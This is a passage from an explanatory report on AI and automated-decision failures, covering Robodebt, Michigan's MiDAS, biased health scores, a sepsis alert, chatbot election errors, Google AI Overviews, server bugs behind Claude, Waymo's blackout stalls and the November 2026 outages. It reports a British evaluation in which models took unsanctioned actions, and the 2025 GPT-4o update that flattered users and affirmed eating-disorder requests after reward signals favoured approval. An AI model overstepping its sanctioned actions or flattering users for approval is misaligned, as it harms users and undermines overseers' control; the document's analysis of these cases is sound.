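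### Causes and frequencies

A good investigation can show how an event happened and which changes would have prevented it. The evidence is strongest for the Tempe crash, because investigators could check the operator's account against the tablet's log and compare two sets of simulations with a physical test. It is weakest for the Air Canada case, because the tribunal never learned how the chatbot worked.

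The choice of a main cause also depends on the investigator's task. The tribunal looked for the party that had to pay. The NTSB looks for ways to prevent the next crash, and federal rules keep it from assigning legal blame. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he blamed Cursor and Railway, and Railway sells services for the kind of agent that deleted the database. All of them could describe the facts accurately and still emphasise different causes.

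No single investigation can show how often such failures happen, because that requires a count of the occasions when nothing went wrong. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. If every trip had carried the same risk, one death in 50,000 trips would fit a true rate anywhere from about one in 9,000 to one in 2 million. Even that range is too precise, because the software changed over time and the route gets attention only because someone died there.

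Uber's earlier minor crashes were little help in predicting the death. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in self-driving mode since September 2016, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. Crane cites several earlier cases in which Cursor's agents had reportedly deleted files or ignored instructions. These suggest that his case was not unique, but he doesn't say how many sessions ended without trouble.

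In the British test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how often the models would do so elsewhere, because the filters were off, some tasks were faulty, and most of the actions came from one long sequence by a single agent. The runs were also not independent, since some agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour it may have missed.

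## Audits and inquiries into errors repeated across many people

Auditors estimate how often a system errs by comparing many of its decisions with the right answers. This method suits repeated errors, such as mistaken demands for a few thousand dollars each or wrong dates for an election, because each one looks like an isolated slip when examined alone.

### Averaged incomes in Australia

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government ran an automated scheme, popularly called Robodebt, to recover welfare benefits it believed it had overpaid. Software compared the income people declared while on benefits with the income their employers reported to the tax office. The benefit depended on earnings in each fortnight, but an employer could report one total for the whole financial year. If the two sources disagreed and the person did not explain why, the software divided the employer's total evenly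 among the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims A$500 a fortnight in benefits for the other 13, correctly declaring that she earns nothing. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, which the software averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. If nobody who earns that much qualifies for the benefit, she appears to owe 13 × A$500, or A$6,500. The scheme usually added a 10% penalty, which would bring the total to A$7,150, even though she was entitled to all the benefits she received. Averaging also understates her earnings while she was working, but this doesn't reduce the debt because she claimed no benefits then.

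Incomes like hers were normal among the people the scheme targeted. According to an analysis of government data in The Conversation, fewer than 3% of people on youth payments and about 5% of those on Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, had a stable income over a financial year. Of those whose income varied, more than 80% had periods when it was over A$200 a fortnight above or below their average. The data go back to 2010–11, so officials could have made much the same comparison before the launch.

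The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), an official inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, found that matching tax records with benefit records predated Robodebt. According to its overview, which *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces at length, staff used to pick about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, contact the person and, if that did not settle the matter, ask the employer for details. Robodebt removed most of this work, and after its full launch in September 2016 it sent out 20,000 notices a week.

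The remaining safeguard was that people could correct the figures online, but they first had to receive the notice, understand it and find payslips up to five years old. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Officials deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters, although pilots in 2015 had already shown that only about 40% of people got in touch. Answering could also harm people, because those who confirmed that the yearly total was right were not warned that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

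The government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. That is roughly A$4,000 each, a sum few people would go to court over. When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the first settlement in 2021, he said the government had actually collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 people. The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

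The first settlement was worth A$1.8 billion, according to iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims*, but consisted mostly of refunds and cancelled debts. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* records only about A$112 million in settlement payments in 2022. The claimants' lawyers appealed after the commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. The New Daily (2026) reported about 125,000 registered claimants, so the new compensation averages A$3,800 each. It put the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. The package of measures that included Robodebt was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

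Robodebt used a fixed rule, not machine learning, and anyone could have checked it with a calculator. It is still relevant to AI because the damage came from applying one wrong assumption to everybody while removing the staff who used to catch such mistakes. A machine-learning model can fail the same way, and its wrong assumption is harder to find because nobody wrote it down.

### Why complaints did not stop the scheme

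By January 2017, newspapers had published many reports of wrong debts, and the Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had explained the problem with averaging to the minister. The commission concluded that the government should have abandoned the scheme or changed it drastically at that point, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

One reason is that a complaint procedure decides only one case. A person who found her old payslips could get her own debt cancelled, but the rule stayed in place for everyone else. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that many tribunal decisions rejected averaging. The tribunal did not routinely publish these first-level decisions, and the department generally did not appeal to the next level, where a ruling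 would have been public. People who won were therefore unlikely to hear about one another's cases. The commission recommended that the departments track important rulings and that the tribunal's successor publish them.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, examined the whole scheme in 2017. The Department of Social Services gave the Ombudsman a new legal opinion in favour of averaging, but not a 2014 opinion that had questioned whether it was lawful. When the Ombudsman asked again, officials handed over the older opinion and said that the process had since changed to meet its concerns. The commission found this explanation untrue. Although the Ombudsman could look across every case, the office still depended on the department for the decisive documents.

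Litigation forced the government to address whether the debts were lawful. In an early test case, the department recalculated Madeleine Masterton's debt as zero, which left the court with nothing to decide. A second claimant, Deanna Amato, continued her case over a debt of less than A$3,000, and in November 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. That month it stopped raising debts based on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it decided to cancel existing debts raised this way.

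### Automated fraud findings in Michigan

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which looked for fraud by comparing claimants' reports with employers' records. Like Robodebt, it could spread earnings evenly, in its case over a quarter, and so assign income to weeks when a person had not worked. A federal appeals court described the procedure in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). MiDAS sent suspects a multiple-choice questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and gave them ten days to answer. If they did not, it could automatically find them guilty of fraud.

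Fraud requires an intention to deceive, and neither a mismatch between two records nor an unanswered questionnaire proves one. After a finding of fraud, the agency could demand the benefits back with a penalty of four times their value, so a person who had supposedly taken $1,000 too much could owe $5,000 before interest. It could also take money from wages and tax refunds.

Claimants and the United Auto Workers union sued in 2015, and the agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year. It then reviewed 22,427 of them and found that 20,965, or 93%, were wrong. *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) gives a fuller count. Of 40,195 fully automated findings, 85% were wrong, as were 44% of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part, for a total of about 44,000 wrong findings. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between the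 two rates does not measure exactly how much they helped, but a 44% error rate is far too high for an effective check.

Michigan refunded about $21 million. In 2022 it agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action, after arguing for years that the claimants had sued too late. Filing deadlines are a particular problem with automated decisions, because some people learned they had been accused only when the state took their tax refunds.

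### A health score that predicted the wrong thing

People harmed by MiDAS and Robodebt received letters, but those harmed by a widely used American health algorithm never learned that it had passed them over, so they could not complain.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as additional nurses and appointments, to people with complex illnesses. The study covered the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital, which automatically considered the 3% of patients with the highest scores for its programme. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients were sicker on average than White patients with the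 same score.

The algorithm did not use race. Its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient would cost in the next year, as a proxy for how much care the patient needed. But at the same level of illness, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less, partly because they had less access to care. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so testing its accuracy would not have revealed the error. Obermeyer and colleagues found it because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results. They calculated that if equally sick patients were treated equally, the share of patients above the cut-off who were Black would rise from 17.7% to 46.5%.

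The developer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. Working with the researchers, it then tried a score that predicted health as well as cost. With this score, the gap in illness between Black and white patients who scored the same fell by 84%. New York State regulators asked the insurer UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary made the algorithm, to stop using it unless the company could show that the algorithm did not discriminate. A single choice of what to predict had affected many people. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers applied tools of this kind to about 200 million Americans a year.

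### A sepsis alert tested from outside

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, which sells medical-records software, offered a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. Epic kept the model's details secret and had published little about how well it worked.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with what happened to the patients in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

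| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays in which the patient developed sepsis | 2,552 |
| Stays with a score high enough for an alert | 6,971 (18%) |
| Sepsis cases above the alert level | 843 (33%) |
| Sepsis cases missed | 1,709 (67%) |
| Patients to examine for each sepsis case found | About 8 |

The model scored a patient who developed sepsis higher than one who did not 63% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, and Epic had reported 76% to 83% in its own documents. The model also flagged only 183 of the sepsis patients whose doctors had been slow to give antibiotics, the group that an early warning could have helped most.

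A nurse on a ward could hardly have discovered this. She sees the false alarms, but a missed case looks just like a patient who needed no alarm, and staff may recognise the sepsis later without checking what the model had predicted. Epic objected that the study ignored the adjustments hospitals were supposed to make before using the model. The objection has some merit, because Wong and colleagues tested only one hospital system. Epic nevertheless revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data.

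In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found a further problem with the original model. Its scores ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers included the whole hospital stay, but 53% of the time when they included only scores from before doctors had ordered a blood culture, a common test for suspected infection. The model was apparently picking up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. Auditors therefore have to check the timing of warnings as well as their accuracy.

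### Chatbots' answers about voting

Before the American elections of 3 November 2026, several groups tested what chatbots told voters. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the largest test. Gardner (2026) reported in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the test had collected 151,872 answers from seven AI services by late October, using questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9% could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. On these questions, Claude gave wrong or outdated answers about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten.

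The results of such tests can depend on how testers access a chatbot. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that two companies objected to an earlier test because it had used their developer interfaces, where their election safeguards did not appear. Anthropic said at the time that it would add its safeguards to the Claude chatbot first and hoped to improve the developer interface later. Testers can avoid this dispute by using the same product as voters, but this is slower, and some companies' products are hard to test automatically.

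*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) gives more detail on the kinds of error. The researchers collected 2,400 answers from six models in June and used official sources to write correct answers to the ordinary voting questions. In English, 12% of the models' answers to these questions were wrong or outdated, and another 16% were correct but left out something a voter needed. Meta's model twice gave the wrong date for the election. DeepSeek's model relied on past elections in 20% of its answers, although the researchers had switched on web search. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, compared with 64% for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. The researchers asked each question only once, used developer interfaces for five of the six models, and chose ten states partly because their rules had recently changed. Their figures are therefore probably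 too pessimistic for the country as a whole.

Both tests found worse service in Spanish. In the June test, 71% of English answers were accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish answers. In the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish voting questions got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. A Spanish-speaking voter who gets a poor answer has no reason to suspect that the English one is better.

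A third test, by the company Forum AI, found a much higher error rate. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported that nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error. Error rates depend on the questions asked, and this test was part of a study of news topics in general, so its result does not contradict the 13.9% for voting logistics.

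These rates also do not measure how many voters acted on a wrong answer. Usage data suggest only that the risk was greatest on Election Day, when questions peaked and voters had the least time to recover from a wrong answer. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reported that 0.51% of American conversations on Claude.ai in a sampled week concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) put the share on Election Day at more than 5%.

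### Errors in AI search summaries

Google puts a summary called an AI Overview above the results of some searches, with links to the pages it draws on, so many people read AI answers without choosing to use a chatbot. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 popular searches in March and April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews, which they split into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. About 4% of the claims conflicted with the pages, and for another 7% the researchers found nothing on the subject in the text they had retrieved. An unsupported claim can still be true, so 11% is not the share of false claims.

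The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a reprinted New York Times article, describes a test in which the AI company Oumi ran 4,326 searches with known answers. The overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had upgraded the underlying model. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%, which makes the remaining errors harder for users to catch. Google objected that the test questions contained errors and did not resemble real searches.

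The article also estimated that Google gives tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. With 5 trillion searches a year and an error rate of 9%, the total would be about 51 million an hour, but only if every search produced an overview. In the study by Xu and colleagues, 13.7% of searches did, which would lower the estimate to about 7 million. Both figures assume that ordinary searches are as difficult as Oumi's questions.

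The results for health questions are more worrying. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) submitted 3,611 health questions in September 2026, most of them long and detailed, and got an overview for 96.4%. The cited pages supported only an estimated 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice. For some questions, physicians had listed in advance a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that an answer should avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for these questions made such a claim. An AI model graded the overviews, but in a check it agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

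Part of the gap between this study and the 11% comes from method. Xu and colleagues checked each claim against all the pages an overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues used only the pages attached to each statement. Half of the popular searches were also about sports. Xu and colleagues found almost no relation between how credible the sources were and how well they supported the claims, and Agnoli and colleagues found no relation between source support and medical accuracy.

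### What auditors need to see

The voting and search tests needed only public access, while the others needed records that an institution controlled.

| Case | Evidence of the pattern | How the auditors got it |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Debt records, legal advice, emails | A royal commission can compel people to hand over documents |
| MiDAS | The file behind each fraud finding | The agency reopened its own files after claimants sued |
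| Health-cost score | Scores, costs and medical results for the same patients | Researchers worked with a hospital's data |
| Sepsis alert | Scores and later diagnoses | Researchers worked at the hospital |
| Voting answers and search summaries | Answers, official rules, cited pages | Researchers asked the questions themselves |

Measuring an error requires less access than explaining it. Wong and colleagues needed only scores and diagnoses, not Epic's code, to show that the alert missed two-thirds of cases. Obermeyer and colleagues could also explain the error they found and suggest a repair, because they knew what the developers had trained the algorithm to predict. Outsiders who can only ask a chatbot questions can estimate how often it is wrong, but they cannot see how many people received a given answer or what those people did next.

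The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia consider requiring agencies to let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and giving a public body the power to audit them. It also recommended that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman. Metaxa and Engler (2026) argue for continuous monitoring of chatbots in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*. A single audit goes out of date when a company changes its model, as Google did between Oumi's two tests.

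Michigan's errors were common enough to find without the large sample that rare errors require. A supervisor who had picked ten of MiDAS's fully automated findings at random and checked them by hand would, on average, have found eight or nine wrong.

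## Reports on faults that hit many users at once

Robodebt and MiDAS repeated their mistakes case by case for years, but a fault in a shared model, set of servers or driving rule can reach every user within days or even minutes. Outsiders can rarely audit such a fault, because the company has often removed it before they start looking. Most of the evidence therefore comes from the companies, which have the logs but also want to protect their reputations.

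### An update that made ChatGPT too agreeable

In April 2025 OpenAI changed GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT supplied them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

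The fault came from the last stage of training. In this stage, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and OpenAI sets their weights. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users can also prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes, including changes to memory and the use of fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

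A modest change in weights can have this effect, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and user approval for the rest, the honest answer scores higher, 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal counts for only 60%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery wherever the same choice comes up.

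OpenAI checked the update in four ways before releasing it:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | No release test tracked sycophancy |
| Safety tests | No failure reported | They dealt mostly with malicious users |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | The trial measured approval, not whether the answers were good for people |
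| Hands-on testing by staff | Some experts said the model "felt" slightly off | OpenAI gave more weight to the other results |

The user trial was a weak check because, like the training, it relied partly on what users approved of. A model that had gone wrong by learning to win approval would therefore do well in the trial. Staff testers judged the model differently, and some of them noticed a problem. However, they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy. The company now calls its decision to go ahead "the wrong call".

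The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had seen enough complaints and internal data to conclude that the model was not working as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which considerably reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

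OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat problems such as deception, invented facts and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if user trials look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy, planned early trials for volunteers in some cases, and said it would announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the faulty update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

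OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, doesn't mention the testers' doubts. In it, the company mainly blames paying too much attention to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison had called that account "relatively thin", but he welcomed the second and compared it to a good report on a service outage (Willison, 2025). Neither account estimates how many people received harmful answers. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users at the time, but not all of them used GPT-4o that weekend, and many asked about things where flattery hardly mattered.

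### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

A model's answers can also get worse without retraining. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the complaints to three overlapping bugs in the software and servers that run the models.

The longest-lasting bug began on 5 August, when the system started sending some short requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers meant for very long texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic among servers, which unintentionally sent many more requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the share reached 16%. About 30% of users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

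A fault in a small share of requests can affect a large share of users because each user sends many messages. If each message has a 0.8% chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Anthropic's routing was "sticky", so a user whose first message went to the wrong server was likely to stay there. This concentrated the errors on fewer people, who were affected more severely. Two users could give opposite but truthful reports about the same model on the same day.

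The other two bugs came from changes in late August. One occasionally made the models insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or make obvious mistakes in code. The other sometimes made the system ignore the most likely next word. Engineers had been suppressing a similar symptom with a workaround since December 2024. In August they fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the software that translates code into instructions for the chips. Whether this bug appeared depended on factors such as how many requests the chips handled together, so the same question could work once and fail the next time.

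Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared. It gives several reasons for the delay:

- Early complaints looked like the ordinary mix of user feedback.
- The company's tests did not pick up the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not reported.
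- The bugs had different symptoms and frequencies on different platforms, which made the decline look random.
- When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change to the traffic.

The original fault was hard to see in test scores, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model gets 90% of test questions right on the correct servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of questions go to the wrong servers, its average score falls by 0.24 percentage points. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by about 0.95 points, which would hide the drop. The test would need about 62,500 questions for the drop to be twice the typical chance variation. If 16% of questions went to the wrong servers, the score would fall by 4.8 points. A 1,000-question test would easily detect that, provided that someone ran it on the servers customers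 were using. Anthropic has since promised to run such tests continuously on its live systems and to develop more sensitive ones.

Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, but the fix took longer to reach all users. On 12 September, *Model output quality* (2025), a notice on the company's status page, reported no ongoing issues. The company later said that a very small number of requests through Google's cloud service were misrouted until 16 September, and that the fix was still being rolled out to Amazon's.

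### Waymo's cars in a power cut

In San Francisco, a cautious rule that worked well for single cars caused trouble when many cars followed it at once. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to about 130,000 customers, roughly a third of the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. A car also sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that its choice was safe.

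Waymo explained in a blog post a few days later that it had introduced these confirmations out of caution in its early days. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but the blackout caused a sudden spike in confirmation requests. Staff fell behind, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. People filmed some of them stopped at intersections with their hazard lights flashing. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

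Delays can grow sharply with fleet size when many cars need help at once. In a hypothetical fleet of 600 cars, 20 staff each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal day, each car asks for help every two hours, which makes five requests a minute, and hardly any car waits. In a blackout, each car needs a confirmation after every five minutes of driving. The staff can then keep only about 200 cars moving while the other 400 stand still, and each car waits about ten minutes for every five it drives. With the same rule and the same staff, a fleet of 200 cars would have only short delays.

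Waymo could therefore have tested one car at a dark signal many times without finding this problem. Stopping to request help is safe for one car, but when hundreds do it, their requests compete for the same staff and the stopped cars block other traffic. The blackout triggered these requests at the same time, so each car's delay depended on the others, a form of what Perrow called tight coupling.

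Waymo said it would update the whole fleet to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark signals more decisively, and would improve its emergency procedures. Fewer confirmations by staff would shorten the queue, but staff would also catch fewer of the mistakes that a single car might make. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how often staff used to correct the cars, which Waymo did not report.

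### The American outages of November 2026

In the week from 12 November 2026, failures disrupted email, flights, banks and a classified government network in the United States. Officials ruled out an attack, and several blamed a rush to fix software security flaws, which AI models had begun finding much faster. If they are right, AI contributed to the failures without making a mistake, because the models found real flaws and people broke other things while fixing them.

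The best evidence for this concerns the banks. Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports that its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, blamed the recent banking problems on security patching prompted by AI. Moynihan spoke on the record and runs one of the affected banks, but his explanation also suits a bank because it presents an outage as a side effect of protecting customers.

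The evidence about the National Security Agency (NSA) is less direct. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate's intelligence committee, linked badly installed patches to the outages at the agency and at banks. The Washington Sun, citing three unnamed people, wrote that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing in private. Stanciuc (2026) repeats this in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, with a warning that her publication had not verified it. Warner's office may have relied on the same private talks, so the two accounts may not be independent. The NSA's public statement mentions only "scheduled routine maintenance", which may or may not have included urgent patches.

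Warner was more cautious than his spokesperson. He called his view preliminary, and his statement established no common cause (IANS, *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, also blamed patches and upgrades to old systems. But Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the failures were distinct and had different causes (Tucker and Toropin, *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down*, 2026).

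Microsoft gave the most detailed explanation of any organisation, and its outage does not fit the patching theory well. Microsoft (2026) traced it to a hidden defect in the version of Windows that its email service used. The defect dated from a July update, according to *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026), so a rush in November did not create it. On 12 November, planned maintenance had left fewer servers available, traffic from another service had moved to them, and North American demand was at its peak. Under this load the defect made servers stop responding, and the system automatically moved their traffic elsewhere.

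Moving traffic away from failed servers, normally a sensible safeguard, helped this failure spread. If ten servers each run at 85% of capacity and two fail, the other eight must run at 106% of capacity. More of them then fail, which further increases the load on the rest. Microsoft's outage was therefore both a common-cause failure, because many servers had the same defect, and a cascade. *Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Charles Lamanna, a senior executive, attributed the outage to three main factors, including the hidden defect.

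| Organisation | What happened | Cause it gave in public | Who specifically blamed rushed patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Email service down for nearly a day | Hidden defect under heavy load | Nobody |
| Federal Aviation Administration, 13 November | Flights stopped nationwide, more than 12,000 cancelled | A flood of network traffic that upset old equipment | Nobody |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Customers had trouble reaching their money | An internal software bug | Warner's office, speaking of banks in general |
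| United Airlines, 16 November | Pilots' applications down for 30 minutes, fewer than 150 flights affected | A technology problem | Nobody |
| NSA, 17 November | Classified internal network down | Routine maintenance | Warner's office and unnamed sources |
| Apple, 17 November | App Store and other services down | An internal update | Nobody |
| Bank of America, same period | Banking problems | Patching prompted by AI | Its chief executive |

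The details of the aviation and airline failures come from Deutscher (2026), *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, and Walker (2026), *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*. "Nobody" means that no one tied that particular outage to a rushed patch, though Clayton's general remarks could apply to any of the outages.

The theory is plausible because the number of patches has grown so much. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, compared with about 170 a year earlier. Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. To use invented odds, if each fix had a one in 10,000 chance of bringing down an important system, the risk of an outage would be 1.7% in a month with 170 fixes and 13% in a month with 1,400. If hurried testing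 doubled the danger of each fix, the 13% would rise to 24%. A growing workload could therefore cause more outages even if each repair were fairly safe.

Other specialists doubt there is anything to explain. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the incidents had little in common and that cascading failures have been happening for decades. The outage-tracking service Downdetector received nearly 6 million problem reports from America in the seven days to 16 November, the most in any week for a year. But it counted only three major outages in the past 30 days, fewer than the typical five, so the bad week could have been chance.

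It is well established that several of these organisations were changing or maintaining their systems when the failures occurred. There is also good testimony that patching caused at least some of the banks' outages. But no organisation has publicly identified a flaw found by AI, the patch for it, and how that patch brought a system down. Without that information, it is impossible to say how many of the outages AI helped to cause, or whether it helped to cause any besides the banks'.

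Even if hurried patches did cause outages, slower patching might have been worse. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff cannot always test every update fully, because attackers can exploit a flaw once it becomes known. He compared the situation to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. This pressure to patch quickly can lead to failures at banks and agencies in the same week, even if they share no software.

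### Speed, reach, detection and repair

| Failure | How fast it spread | Reach | Time to notice | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About a day | Users of the updated model | About three days from the start of the release | About a day to restore the old version |
| Claude routing bug | Slowly for 24 days, then quickly | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, 16% in the worst hour | About three weeks until an investigation | First corrected after 30 days, later on some platforms |
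| Waymo | Within hours | Cars in the blackout and the traffic around them | Visible in the streets at once | Service suspended that evening, software changes later |
| November outages | Minutes to hours | From fewer than 150 flights to an email service with 450 million users | Almost at once | From 30 minutes to nearly a day |

The failures that stopped a service were the easiest to notice. Grounded planes and unreachable mailboxes were obvious, whereas GPT-4o and Claude kept producing fluent answers during their faults. A fault that is hard to notice can do as much damage as an obvious one if it lasts longer. If Claude's traffic was steady, misrouting 0.8% of requests for 24 days sent about as many to the wrong servers as misrouting 16%, the peak rate, for 29 hours would have.

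It is hard to compare how widely these faults spread because each organization chose what to publish. OpenAI did not estimate how many conversations its update affected. Anthropic gave percentages for the routing bug but not for the other two bugs. Waymo reported how many dark traffic signals its cars had crossed but not how many cars got stuck, and the NSA described the scope of its outage only as "some internal systems". These accounts are more reliable on what changed and when, which an organization can read from its logs, than on how much harm followed.

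Central control also makes repair easier. OpenAI restored the old model for everyone without asking users to do anything, whereas after the November outages each organisation had to find and fix its own fault. A company has this advantage only for systems it controls directly, which is why Anthropic's correction reached some customers later than others. Restoring a model also does not undo the effects of advice that people have already followed.

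A company that can send a fix to all its users within an hour can spread a fault just as quickly, because both go out by the same route. One of Anthropic's bugs came from an attempt to fix another. The usual protection is to try a change on a few users first. OpenAI did this in a user trial, and Anthropic normally does it by releasing changes to small "canary" groups. A small trial limits the damage only if someone measures what is going wrong. OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and Anthropic's tests were too coarse to detect a fault that affected fewer than one request in a hundred.

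## Incident databases and mandatory reports

Few AI failures have a detailed public account, and the companies involved wrote many of those accounts. To learn whether failures are becoming more common, researchers use public databases, which collect thousands of shorter records. Some governments have begun to require companies to report the worst events. Databases and reporting laws both miss much of what goes wrong, and they miss some kinds of failure far more often than others.

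### Three public collections

The AI Incident Database depends on volunteers. Mengesha and colleagues, who examined how the main collections work, counted 1,460 incidents in it in 2026. It had received 5,866 submissions, mostly news articles, and 123 named contributors had sent in 84% of them. Most contributors submit articles they happen to read. Editors decide what to include using Atherton and McGregor's checklist. A report must describe a specific event that would not have happened without the AI system, and the harm must go beyond ordinary friction. Editors also check that a later article or lawsuit about an old event is not added as a new entry.

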